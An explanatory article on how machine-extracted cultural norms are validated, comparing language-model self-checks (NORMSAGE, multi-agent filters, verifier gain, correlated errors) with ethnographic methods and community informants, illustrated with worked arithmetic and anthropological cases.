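# Checking machine-extracted cultural norms: model self-checks compared with community informants

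## What is a machine-extracted norm, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Machine extraction of cultural norms means using language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce more of it, to read conversations, websites and documents and write down the social norms of the people in them. The result is a list of sentences such as "In culture X, it is polite to Y". Many of these systems then ask a language model, often the same one that wrote the sentence, whether the norm is correct. Ethnographers, who have been recording other people's norms for more than a century, check their work by comparing the readings of several coders and taking interpretations back to the people they describe. They also question many informants (members of a group who tell a researcher how people do things there) to find out what the group shares. Whether a model's answer can replace any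 of these checks depends on what a norm is and how a sentence describing one can be wrong.

### What counts as a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm by the beliefs that sustain it. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) asks the reader to imagine being the last person alive. A broken chair in the corner would still exist, but the norm of telling the truth would not, because nobody would be left to expect it of anyone.

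The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) presents her definition, which starts from a group and a rule for a type of situation. Members have *empirical expectations* if they believe that enough of the group follow the rule in that situation. They have *normative expectations* if they believe that enough of the group expect them to follow it too, and may punish them if they don't. Their preference for following the rule is conditional, meaning they would lose it without these expectations. "Enough" has no fixed value, because people differ in how many others must conform before they do. A norm, then, is a shared expectation in a group about what people do and should do in a given situation.

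This separates norms from common practice. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, and most would continue even if their neighbours stopped. Counting behaviour can also miss a norm. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported in 1972 that starving hunters among the Ik, a people of East Africa, hunted alone and avoided accepting gifts so that nobody could call on them to share. An observer would have recorded very little sharing, but a norm of sharing explains the hunters' behaviour.

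Bicchieri separates moral obligations from social norms by the excuses people accept. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable defence for not paying dues, but few would accept "all the other soldiers did it" as a defence for murdering prisoners. Moral rules hold whatever others do, although she concedes that the line between the moral and the social is debatable.

Personal opinion is the easiest of these to mistake for a norm, because it is what people report when someone asks what they think. In a study cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. A survey of their opinions would have missed the signs of a norm against such tenants that a survey of their expectations would have found. Philosophers disagree about how much private opinion should count.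 Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors hold that a norm exists only if a significant proportion of the group have the supporting attitude themselves and a significant proportion know it. On their account, a rule that everyone privately dislikes but believes the others want is hardly a norm, though Bicchieri would count it as one.

### From a conversation to a sentence

*NORMSAGE* (Fung et al., 2022) introduced the first system to extract norms from dialogue, and its method is typical. The program cuts a transcript into five-line pieces. It puts a short description of the context before each piece and a question about the norms after it, and GPT-3, a language model much weaker than today's, answers in English sentences. If Wikipedia has a summary of the film or series, the program first prompts the model to identify each character's culture at the country or state level, then includes those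 labels in the question. Each resulting sentence is a candidate norm, meaning that a model has produced it and nobody has yet confirmed it. Its wording doesn't show whether its content came from the five lines or from what the model absorbed in training about the culture named in the label.

People want machine-extracted lists of norms because the older lists were slow to make and narrow. Researchers had paid crowd workers to write rules of thumb about posts on Reddit, most of them American. Fung and colleagues' system took 8.6 seconds per dialogue, which they estimate is more than ten times the speed of human annotators. It produced over 20,500 distinct norms, 1,250 of them specific to a culture. They hope software can use these norms to notice when a speaker breaks one and to help people from different cultures avoid giving offence. They also warn that some of the norms may be stereotypes,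 that norms change over time, and that the system does not distinguish levels within a culture, such as Cantonese and Chinese.

Their idea of a norm is looser than Bicchieri's. Of the six culture-specific examples they display, four describe what is "common" or "not uncommon" (heavier lunches in Taiwan, for instance) and one describes what is "normal". Only the sixth concerns approval: in India, it is polite to always offer guests food and drink, even if they decline.

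### Insiders, outsiders and winks

Anthropologists use the terms "emic" and "etic" to describe what is difficult about a sentence like that. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020), in *Emic and etic*, trace them to the linguist Kenneth Pike, who coined them in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". An etic description uses categories that the researcher brings and can apply anywhere. An emic description uses the distinctions that matter to the people themselves. For example, a Scot and a Londoner pronounce the *r* in "great" quite differently, so a phonetician's etic description records two sounds. An emic description treats them as one sound, because English speakers hear the same word. It does separate *r* from *l*, because swapping them turns "rip" into "lip".

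The anthropologist Marvin Harris adopted the terms and defined them more sharply in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (1976). An emic statement rests on distinctions that the actors regard as appropriate, and an etic statement on distinctions that the community of scientific observers judges appropriate. In his best-known case, farmers in southern India told him that they fed male and female calves alike, but the figures showed that male calves died far more often. The farmers explained that males were weaker. Harris concluded that they had no use for male draught animals, could not slaughter them under Hindu rules, and were starving them by pulling them off the teat. The farmers may have been right about their norm but wrong about their conduct.

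A sentence about what is polite in India is an emic claim, meaning that it is true or false according to what hosts and guests there count as polite. Counting how often hosts bring out tea would not settle it. But the model supplies the wording, and "polite", "guest" and "decline" carry the distinctions of English. Pike thought that research had to begin with outside categories, and that the researcher would replace them one by one on learning which distinctions the insiders made. Extraction on its own stops before any of them are replaced.

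Another anthropologist, Clifford Geertz, illustrates the difficulty in *Thick Description* with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is signalling to a friend. A third boy does the same to mock the second boy's clumsy wink. A camera would record identical movements. A thin description covers only the movement, while a thick description also includes its purpose, its intended audience and the shared code that made it a wink. Geertz adds that even an ethnographer's notes are "our own constructions of other people's constructions" of what they are doing.

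Geertz also had an objection that applies even to an accurate list of norms. Some of his colleagues defined a culture as whatever one must know to behave acceptably in it, so they thought describing it meant writing out rules that would let a stranger pass for a native. Geertz compared this to confusing a Beethoven quartet with its score. Someone who had memorised the rules might wink at the right moment and still not understand the joke. The objection limits what a list can achieve, but lists can also contain errors, and these are worth finding.

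Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about machines. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, they argue that language models, because they work in words, could help produce thick descriptions on a scale that no team of anthropologists could manage. They add that words alone do not make a description thick. A thumbs-up signifies approval in Western countries and contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa, and a thick description includes the context a reader needs to know which is meant. By that standard, "In culture X, it is polite to Y" is thin because it specifies only a group and an act.

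### Hamlet among the Tiv

Careful people misread too. In *Shakespeare in the Bush*, published in the magazine Natural History in 1966, the American anthropologist Laura Bohannan recalls telling the story of *Hamlet* to elders of the Tiv, a people of West Africa. She had become sure that the play had only one possible interpretation and that anyone would see it. The elders told her that dead men cannot walk, so the ghost must have been an omen sent by a witch. They were delighted that Claudius had married his brother's widow within about a month of the funeral, because among the Tiv a younger brother marries the widow and becomes a father to her children. They attributed Hamlet's madness to witchcraft and blamed Claudius, because only a relative in the male line could have bewitched him.

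Bohannan's objections did not change the elders' interpretation. One elder concluded that Laertes, in debt from fighting and gambling, had drowned Ophelia by witchcraft to sell her body to the witches. Bohannan answered that the body was found and buried, and that Laertes had jumped into the grave. The elder took this as confirmation, telling the others that Laertes clearly had bad intentions for his sister's body. When she finished, her elderly host congratulated her on telling the story with very few mistakes and offered to have the elders teach her the true meaning of other stories.

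This is one anecdote, told for comedy, and Bohannan caused some of the confusion herself, because the nearest word she could find for "scholar" also meant "witch". It is still useful because the elders reasoned well. They filled the gaps in a foreign story with norms that did hold among the Tiv, and their account was fluent, confident and consistent, as a correct one would also have been. A model that fills the gaps in an Indian dinner scene from American writing about dinner is in much the same position, and its explanation can be just as fluent.

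### Six kinds of misreading

A misreading is an error about a norm, and it helps to be specific about which part of the norm is wrong.

| Kind | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented norm | Nobody holds the expectation | Most people in a town eat a large lunch; the list has a rule that they should |
| Wrong group | The norm belongs to other people, or to more or fewer of them | Bicchieri's imaginary motorcycle club insists on red bandannas; the list has all motorcyclists wearing them |
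| Wrong scope | The norm applies in other situations | A rule for funerals becomes a rule for every family visit |
| Wrong force | The norm is stricter or looser than the sentence | Holding a door open, a small courtesy, becomes a duty |
| Wrong meaning | The act is right and its significance is wrong | An insulting thumbs-up goes down as a sign of approval |
| Omission | A norm, or a condition that members think essential, is missing | The list has Tiv widows marrying a husband's brother, and leaves out whether the brothers had the same mother |

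These kinds of error overlap. A missing condition is an omission, but it also usually makes the norm's scope too wide. A norm that is missing altogether is harder to catch than the other errors, because nothing on the list shows that it is missing.

### Offering food in India

The sentence about Indian hosts comes from *Outsourced*, an American comedy about a salesman whose company sends him to India to train his replacement. This is probably the film rather than the later, better-known television sitcom of the same name, because the summary that Fung and colleagues gave the model lists Josh Hamilton as the salesman, Todd Anderson. They had 123 turns of its dialogue, compared with thousands for each of the television series in their collection.

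The sentence is right in Bicchieri's sense only if there is a group whose hosts mostly offer food, believe that others expect them to, and would do so less if they stopped believing this. A host who feeds every visitor as a religious duty, whatever the neighbours think, is not following a social norm in this sense. The group also needs to be specified, because India has more than 1.4 billion people and the sentence could be true of one region, religion or class and false of another. "Guests" might mean cousins, a new neighbour or a foreign manager. "Always" might mean on every visit or several times in one visit. "Even if they decline" might mean that the host should offer once despite expecting a refusal, offer again after a refusal, or bring the food regardless.

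The script can also be a source of error, because a comedy about an American abroad has reason to pick out and exaggerate whatever will surprise an American. If a character presses food on Todd, the American, because the scene needs a joke or because the character wants something from him, the extracted norm may be invented. The norm may also be real, but drawn from the model's training text, with the scene doing little more than prompting the model to recall it.

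Assigning a norm to the wrong group is an error almost built into this method. Before the model saw any dialogue from the film, an earlier step had labelled Todd "American" and Puro, the man he trains, "Indian". The prompt for that step called for nothing more specific than a country or state, so a habit of Puro's family or class can only be recorded as a habit of India. Fung and colleagues also show the sentence beside an American counterpart, that people in America more commonly just let guests decline. A reader will take the pair as a difference between two nations, when the real difference might be between grandmothers and office workers in either country.

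The scope is wrong if the norm applies only to visitors in a home but the sentence also covers customers in a shop or a lodger who pays for meals. The force is uncertain because "polite" can describe either a kindness that people appreciate or a minimum whose absence would shame the household. The meaning depends on how the refusal is understood. Where good manners require a guest to say no the first time, the refusal is a formality, and a host who offers again is not overriding the guest's wishes. An outsider who learned the sentence without knowing this would behave correctly but believe that Indian hosts ignore what their guests want. The sentence also omits the guest's side of the exchange, such as whether one must eventually accept a little, as well as when a host should stop and which foods would insult the guest.

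### Agreement and truth

If ten people read the 123 turns and all conclude that the dialogue supports the sentence, their judgment is reliable. Reliability is the degree to which coders, or repeated measurements, give the same answer. Validity is the degree to which that answer is true of what it claims to describe, in this case hosts in India. Ten readers in Ohio who grew up on the same films could agree perfectly and be wrong about every household in Lucknow. The Tiv elders agreed that Claudius did well to marry Gertrude. Their verdict was reliable, and it was valid as evidence about marriage among the Tiv, but not as a reading of Shakespeare's Denmark.

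Low reliability is still a warning. If a person or a model answers "yes" on Monday and "no" on Tuesday to the same question about the same norm, one of the answers is wrong. But high reliability doesn't show that the answers are right, because it measures only whether they agree with one another, and they can all repeat the same mistake. Checking whether the sentence about food is valid requires evidence from the hosts and guests it describes.

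## How do language models check the norms they extract?

Fung and colleagues' program checked each candidate norm by prompting GPT-3, the model that had written it, with two more questions, and stored the norms that passed both. It did not consult any Indian hosts or guests. This is a self-check, in which a program prompts the model that produced a candidate norm to assess whether the norm is correct or whether the source supports it. Later systems also use self-checks, but they differ in details that affect which errors a check can catch.

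### Two questions and two thresholds

The first question is about correctness. The program shows GPT-3 the sentence alone, without the dialogue, and asks: "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?" The prompt calls for a yes or a no, followed by an explanation. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, Fung and colleagues could measure how strongly GPT-3 leaned towards each answer. Their confidence score is

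confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

and the program drops any norm that scores below 0.7.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-3 gave "yes" a probability of 0.60 for the sentence about Indian hosts and "no" a probability of 0.20, with the other 0.20 spread over other words. The score would be 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75, and the norm would be kept. With 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be 0.625, and the norm would be dropped. The threshold requires "yes" to be at least two and a third times as likely as "no". Other words don't count toward the score, so probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 would also give 0.75, even though GPT-3 would then be very unlikely to begin with either answer. A score of 0.75 does not imply that three in four such sentences are true, or that three in four Indian hosts behave this way.

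The wording also fails to separate whether a norm exists from whether it is acceptable. For example, landlords can have a rule against renting to unmarried couples that an outsider finds unacceptable. If a model answers "no" to a sentence stating that rule, the answer may mean either that the rule doesn't exist or that it is wrong, and the score is the same.

The second question is whether the source bears on the norm, which is called grounding. The program prompts GPT-3 with both the norm and the dialogue to explain whether the conversation entails the norm, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. The grounding score is the combined probability of "entails" and "contradicts" divided by the total for all three answers, and the threshold is 0.6. A contradiction counts in the norm's favour because people often reveal a norm by breaking it. In a scene from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom about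 a Pakistani family, Mr Khan talks over a man called Dave. GPT-3 labelled this a contradiction of a norm of listening to others, so the scene counts as evidence for the norm. If the probabilities were 0.35 for "entails", 0.30 for "contradicts" and 0.35 for "irrelevant", the norm would pass with a score of 0.65, even though the model gave almost equal probabilities to the characters keeping the norm and breaking it.

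Finally, the program removes duplicates. It converts each norm into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards a new norm if its similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.95, where 1 means identical. This shortens the list but doesn't check whether the norms are true.

### How well GPT-3 graded its own norms

The two questions improved the output. Crowd workers rated norms from 100 samples of dialogue on a scale of 1 to 5. Norms from GPT-3 averaged 2.8 for correctness without checking and about 4 with the two questions. The share of norms that workers picked as among the best for their dialogue rose from 25.5% to 51.3%.

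Fung and colleagues tested more directly whether GPT-3 could tell correct norms from incorrect ones. They had crowd workers label a random set of extracted norms, kept those on which at least three workers agreed, and assembled 100 norms, half of them correct. GPT-3 classified 81 of the 100 correctly, and T0pp, a model they describe as sixteen times smaller, classified 82 correctly.

The gap was wider on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct norm scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. GPT-3 reached 85.3% and T0pp 92.0%. Fifty correct and fifty incorrect norms make 2,500 pairs, so GPT-3 put roughly 370 of them in the wrong order and T0pp about 200.

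Fung and colleagues think the reason may be that GPT-3 had written the norms it was grading, and so tended to treat its own content or phrasing as a sign of correctness. Their test fits this explanation but cannot establish it, because the two models also differed in training, T0pp did not grade norms of its own, and the sample was only a hundred norms. They still thought GPT-3 worth using for its explanations, which people rated 4.2 out of 5, against 1.0 for T0pp's circular ones. Choosing between the models by their explanations would therefore have favored GPT-3, even though it ranked the norms less well.

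The labels call for some caution. Dropping every norm on which fewer than three workers agreed probably removed the hardest cases. The guidelines for the rating study defined a correct norm as one that, as far as the worker knows, people agree is true. Their example was that assigning tasks by expertise leads to better project outcomes. That is a claim about management, and its truth does not depend on what people in the office expect of each other. A worker who followed the example would be marking sentences as believable, which is a lower standard than showing that a group holds a norm.

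Another test checked more directly whether norms had been assigned to the wrong group. The researchers took pairs of contradictory norms from two cultures, hid the cultures' names, and asked annotators familiar with both to match each norm to its culture. The annotators were right 80% of the time overall and 82% of the time for American and Indian pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The result shows that the sentences matched what the annotators associated with each culture, but stereotypes would also do well on this test because people recognise them.

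### Supported by the source, but wrong

A norm is grounded if the source text supports it and correct if it is true of the group it describes, and it can be either without the other. Fung and colleagues also extracted from *Citizen Khan* the norm that in Pakistani culture it is "not uncommon" for a bride and groom not to meet until their wedding day. If a character in the scene says so, the norm is grounded. If the writers were exaggerating for a laugh, the norm is still grounded but wrong, and a more accurate grounding check would be more likely to pass it. GPT-3 might also produce a true norm from its training that has nothing to do with the five lines it was given, and the grounding check should reject that norm.

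The check made errors even in the task it was designed to do. On 100 test items, it distinguished relevant norms from irrelevant ones 79% of the time. When it also had to classify a norm as followed or broken, its accuracy was 68%, rising to 80% when the prompt named the speaker in question.

One reply to the worry about sitcoms comes from *VideoNorms* (2025), a dataset of norms in clips from American and Chinese shows, which cites sociological research to argue that scripted television strongly reflects real expectations. This is plausible when a show portrays the society that made it, but much less so for an American comedy about India.

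It is hard to know how often a grounded norm is wrong, because the right answer is usually in dispute. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing the norms. In its experiment, a small community of AI agents debates exam questions while following an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. A newcomer who breaks the rule gets only "No response" from the others. A second model helps the newcomer by reading transcripts of the debates and working out the rule.

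In one version, the members also had some harmless habits that nobody enforced, such as using the made-up word "velmish". The models included these habits in the rule anyway. One inferred norm required the correct symbol, a second symbol, the word "side" and "velmish". All four were in the transcripts, so a check against the source would have found plenty of support for the norm. One design copied the habits even though it revised its guess through a structured self-critique. Paying attention to which messages the community had refused to answer reduced the copying. These are formatting rules among programs, much simpler than table manners, but recording a common habit as a requirement is a familiar mistake for observers.

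### What a self-check throws away

A filter can also discard good norms, and Pujari and Goldwasser (2024) published enough figures in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations* to work out how many. They had GPT-3.5 write about 110,000 descriptions of norms and violations for some 23,000 Chinese conversations from television series, online forums and chats. Three native annotators judged whether each description in a sample of 726 was relevant to its conversation, and found 81% relevant.

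Pujari and Goldwasser tried two filters. The first was self-verification, which prompts a model to reconsider its judgment. The second was a multi-agent check, which divides the work among copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy writes criteria from a few good and bad examples, another scores each description against those criteria, a third tests whether the criteria are robust, and a fourth decides whether to keep the description.

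Each filter has two reported scores. *Quality* is the share of remaining descriptions that are good, and *retention* is the share of the original good descriptions that survive. Self-verification raised quality from 81% to 82.2% with a retention of 73%. The multi-agent check reached a quality of 88.4% and retained 91.3% of the good descriptions. The two scores together determine how many bad descriptions a filter caught, though neither measures this directly.

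Of every 100 descriptions, 81 were good and 19 were bad. Self-verification kept 73% of the good ones, or 59.1. Good descriptions made up 82.2% of everything it kept, so it kept 59.1 / 0.822 = 71.9 descriptions in total, including 12.8 bad ones. It therefore discarded 6.2 bad descriptions and 21.9 good ones. The same calculation gives the figures for the multi-agent check.

| Per 100 descriptions | Good kept | Bad kept | Good discarded | Bad discarded |
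|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 81 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-verification | 59.1 | 12.8 | 21.9 (27%) | 6.2 (33%) |
| Multi-agent check | 74.0 | 9.7 | 7.0 (9%) | 9.3 (49%) |

Self-verification was barely better than chance. Discarding 28% of the descriptions at random would have removed 28% of the good ones and 28% of the bad ones. Nearly four-fifths of the descriptions that self-verification rejected were good. The multi-agent check was much better at telling good descriptions from bad, though it still accepted about half of the bad ones. The comparison doesn't show that the extra agents were the reason, since this check was also given examples of good and bad descriptions.

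The multi-agent check had a smaller advantage on a harder task, judging whether a norm was kept or broken in a conversation. Annotators found that only 60.3% of the model's verdicts were right before filtering. Self-verification raised this to 64.3% and the multi-agent check to 66.1%. By the same arithmetic, self-verification removed 38% of the wrong verdicts and the multi-agent check 37%. The multi-agent check did better only because it discarded fewer right verdicts, and about a third of the verdicts it kept were still wrong.

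"Good" in the table means relevant to the conversation. The annotators did not judge whether the norm holds in China, although they were well placed to. In one published example, a mother objects to her son's attachment to a classmate, and his father defends him. GPT-3.5 listed a norm that children should listen to and obey their parents, then described the mother as breaking "the cultural norm of respecting children's autonomy and choices in relationships". The second norm is relevant to the quarrel, but the annotations don't show whether Chinese families of this kind hold it or the model brought it in from somewhere else. The multi-agent check did score how widely Chinese society has adopted a norm, but the annotators made no judgments to compare those scores with.

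Another published example contains an error that readers can spot without knowing about China. A pregnant woman and the baby's father discuss when to go to the hospital. The model attached a norm of respect for family elders to the conversation, although there is no elder in it. It also recorded that a younger relative had shown respect to an older one, and rated its own work "accurate".

Pujari and Goldwasser acknowledge that close to 10% of their data is still noise after checking. They argue that collecting this many norms from culturally proficient people would have been impractical or hugely expensive, and that researchers should document the errors at each stage.

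### Better sources, same question

Grounding is more useful when the source is good. Instead of sitcoms, *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) uses health profiles of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The profiles come from Mosaica, a knowledge base whose experts spent months interviewing and working with the communities. A Gemini model condensed them into 95 norms about how patients behave, and the researchers checked each one by hand for fabrication.

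This human check is complete, but it still tests only whether the norms are grounded in the profiles. If a profile is wrong about Nepali patients, the norm drawn from it is wrong too. Looking for invented norms also won't reveal which ones Gemini left out, even though the prompt asked for an exhaustive list.

The prompt also introduced an error by telling Gemini to rewrite any norm about communication as a norm about communicating with an AI. It suggested leaving out norms that would no longer apply, such as titles of respect. As a result, the list describes Chinese patients as deferring to "the AI's advice as an authority figure" and Afghans, particularly women, as strongly preferring "a female-coded voice or persona" for sensitive matters. The interviews were about doctors and nurses, so they don't show whether people have the same expectations of software. The researchers' search for invented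 norms gave them no reason to flag this change, because they had asked for it.

Later in the same project, GPT-5.2 checked whether simulated patients behaved as their assigned norms required. On a sample, it agreed with each of two human annotators more than 75% of the time. This check provides no evidence that the listed norms fit real patients.

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 610 norms from existing datasets, covering 124 countries and regions, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write everyday scenarios around them. Separate prompts then asked a model whether each reworded norm had support in the original or its scene and, to check scope, whether it kept the conditions under which the original applied. A rule for funerals that had turned into a rule for every family visit should fail the scope check. The original norms were the standard throughout. Later, a model judge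 (a language model that rates text, whether or not it wrote it) compared the finished norms with reference norms, and two people scored 200 chatbot responses in a similar way, so an error in a reference norm would count as correct.

In other checks, a model answers a narrower question than whether a norm is true. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) used GPT-5 to filter facts extracted about Japan by whether each one was cultural, which raised the accuracy of the extraction from 89% to 94%. A false statement about Japanese culture would pass this filter. *CultureForest* (2026) took its norms from the Cultural Atlas, an expert-verified reference site, and estimated how strict they were with a prompt asking whether it is ever acceptable to violate each one ("yes", "sometimes" or "no"). It dropped norms with a unanimous "yes" and required every exam question to include at least one strict "no". People checked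 the finished questions, but the strictness ratings came from the prompt.

### Judging norms by their usefulness

Some researchers test whether the norms are useful rather than whether they are true. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, had models write norms from a few answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. They then measured whether a model given these norms came closer to the majority answers on other survey questions. The best method raised their largest model's score from 65.55 to 68.24 out of 100. Norms that the model wrote from the topic alone still raised it to 66.40.

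A list can help with this task without containing any norms in Bicchieri's sense. One published example is that most Americans believe in life after death. This may well be true, and it would help predict how Americans answer questions about heaven, but it describes what people believe, not what they expect of one another.

Prediction is a stronger test when it concerns enforcement. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), a study of the forum site Reddit, criticises earlier work for extracting a community's norms without testing whether they predict what its moderators remove. Removed posts record actual sanctions, so a norm that fails to predict them is suspect, even if a model rates it as correct. Most settings whose norms people want to extract, such as family dinners, leave no such record.

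### When people from the group do the checking

Several recent projects involve people from the cultures concerned, but ask them very different things. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o for chains of everyday actions in five countries, without using any source text. Their automatic clean-up removed only duplicates and malformed entries, about 4% of the English-language ones. Two native evaluators per country then judged the results. They marked 81% of the English-language statements correct for Indonesia and almost 97% for England.

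The evaluators counted a statement as correct if both actions were valid and the link between them made sense. By that standard, "if someone gives a gift, they get thanked" is correct anywhere. The evaluators judged separately whether a statement was specific to the country. For Egypt, they accepted 82.8% of the Arabic statements as correct but only 13.4% as culturally specific, so the first figure alone would overstate GPT-4o's knowledge of Egypt.

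Native speakers or cultural experts also reviewed the norms in *NormGenesis* (2025), a collection of dialogues in Korean, English and Chinese, to confirm that they were fluent and culturally plausible. Plausibility is a weak test for a misreading, since a good guess by an outsider is plausible too. A model had also drafted the Korean norms first and then helped adapt the English and Chinese ones to line up with them, so the categories that mattered in Korean culture shaped the other two lists. Reviewing single sentences would not reveal this problem. For *VideoNorms*, three trained annotators with a relevant cultural background edited everything that Gemini 2.0 had written about each clip. They could correct its account of what the characters were doing, which is a better check on grounding than a second prompt.

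*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough of these reviews. The researchers turned norms from existing datasets into pairs of pictures. One pair shows a gift of four koi on a plate in Japan, where the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", and a harmless gift of three. Models filtered the pictures first. Then 212 annotators from the 16 countries concerned labelled each picture as appropriate, inappropriate or neutral, with three annotators per pair, and were free to contradict the intended label. Of the 8,456 pairs that passed the models' filter, 3,272 (39%) also passed the annotators' review.

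The other 61% included more than false norms. The annotators also rejected badly drawn pictures and pairs that did not show the same norm, and the researchers dropped pairs with no majority or with the same label on both pictures. Still, people from the country judged what counts as an offence there, which none of the self-checks can do. They never saw norms about attitudes, such as staying humble, because GPT-4o had already screened out whatever a picture could not show.

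## Why can a model miss its own misreading?

A self-check can pass a misreading for two separate reasons. First, whatever led the model to write a false norm also leads it to accept that norm when prompted to check it. Fung and colleagues suspected this when a smaller model ranked GPT-3's norms better than GPT-3 did. Second, the model may lack the knowledge needed to spot the error. A model that has learned nothing about how hosts in Lucknow differ from hosts in Karachi cannot reject a sentence that confuses them, even if a different model wrote it. A second model may be less likely to repeat the first model's error, but it supplies the missing knowledge only if it learned what the first model did not.

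### What a second check adds

Suppose that 80 of every 100 candidate norms are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones. It keeps 72 correct norms and 10 incorrect ones, so 88% (72/82) of the norms it accepts are correct. These numbers are hypothetical, but Pujari and Goldwasser's multi-agent check on Chinese conversations performed almost exactly this well.

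Now a second checker with the same two rates goes through the 82 survivors. If it is independent of the first, the first checker's mistakes are no guide to the second's. It keeps 90% of the 72 right norms, or 64.8, and half of the 10 wrong ones, or 5. The accepted norms are then 64.8 / 69.8 = 93% right. After *n* independent checks,

share right = (0.8 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ)

which gives 96% for three checks. But if the program sends the same question to the same model and gets the same answers, 82 norms go in and 82 come out. They have passed two checks and are still 88% right.

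Most real checkers fall between these cases. For example, a second checker might accept 80% of the wrong norms that the first checker accepted and 20% of those that it rejected. Tested alone, this checker would accept half of all wrong norms, so its test results would match those of an independent one. Used after the first checker, it would remove only 2 wrong norms and throw away 7.2 right ones.

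| Second check | Right norms kept | Wrong norms kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| Repeats the first answers | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| Partly dependent | 64.8 | 8 | 89% |
| Independent | 64.8 | 5 | 93% |

How much a checker adds therefore depends on its accuracy and on whether it accepts the same wrong norms as the checker before it.

### Accepting one's own mistakes

Most measurements of this dependence come from questions with an answer key, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of test questions, ranging from Sudoku puzzles to social science exams. One model answered each question, then the same model or another one judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers calculated the *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that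 are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the invented example, the first check has a gain of 8 percentage points.

The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers. It was a little larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family (a developer's series of related models), and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or others in their family had written, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Models also accepted more wrong answers when the other model's solutions were more similar to their own.

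The gain may be small partly because newer models often check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that has already fixed the errors it can find leaves few for a separate check to catch. This improves the answers but doesn't make the separate check more useful, because the remaining errors are those the model's own checking missed.

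*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models favour their own errors. Six models answered questions about medical images. Each then judged wrong answers from all six, without labels showing which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for the fact that some models accept more wrong answers regardless of the source, and that some models' errors are easier to believe. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. Odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. At these ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept between about 70% and 90% of comparable errors of its own. In ordinary self-checks, the six models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average.

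When the researchers hid answers they knew to be wrong and had the model start again, the new answer matched the old error, or was compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. The model usually misread the image in the same way without seeing its earlier answer, so seeing that answer was not the main cause of the error. Similarly, a program that extracted norms twice from the same five lines of dialogue and kept those that came up both times would still keep any misreading the model repeated, though it would remove those that appeared only once.

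Narrower questions did better in another test, in which the program used a rival answer to work out the smallest visible difference between the two possibilities, then had the model look for that difference without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. For the sentence about Indian hosts, a comparable question would be whether the host in the scene offers food again after the guest refuses. The model could check that in the transcript, so narrow questions might improve grounding. But unlike a medical image, which usually contains the evidence needed to settle the question, a film script does not contain the evidence about households in India.

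A model's output may still be wrong even when its own checks rarely contradict it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce something to a specification, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether the result met the specification. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on medical exam questions.

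The association appears only when comparing models, and within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes on it. Ten models are too few to show that consistency causes mistakes, but the finding is a reason not to choose a model for norm extraction just because it seldom rejects what it wrote.

### Mistakes that different models share

In Lu and colleagues' tests, checking with another company's model worked better than a self-check, but it doesn't provide the independence in the bottom row of the table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. In the most striking case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Accurate models agreed on their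 errors more than inaccurate ones did, so the two best models available may make the same mistakes.

Forecasting errors show a similar pattern. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions correlated at .74 to .82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Proposed causes include overlapping training text and similar training methods. But these correlations probably overstate how much bias the models share, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

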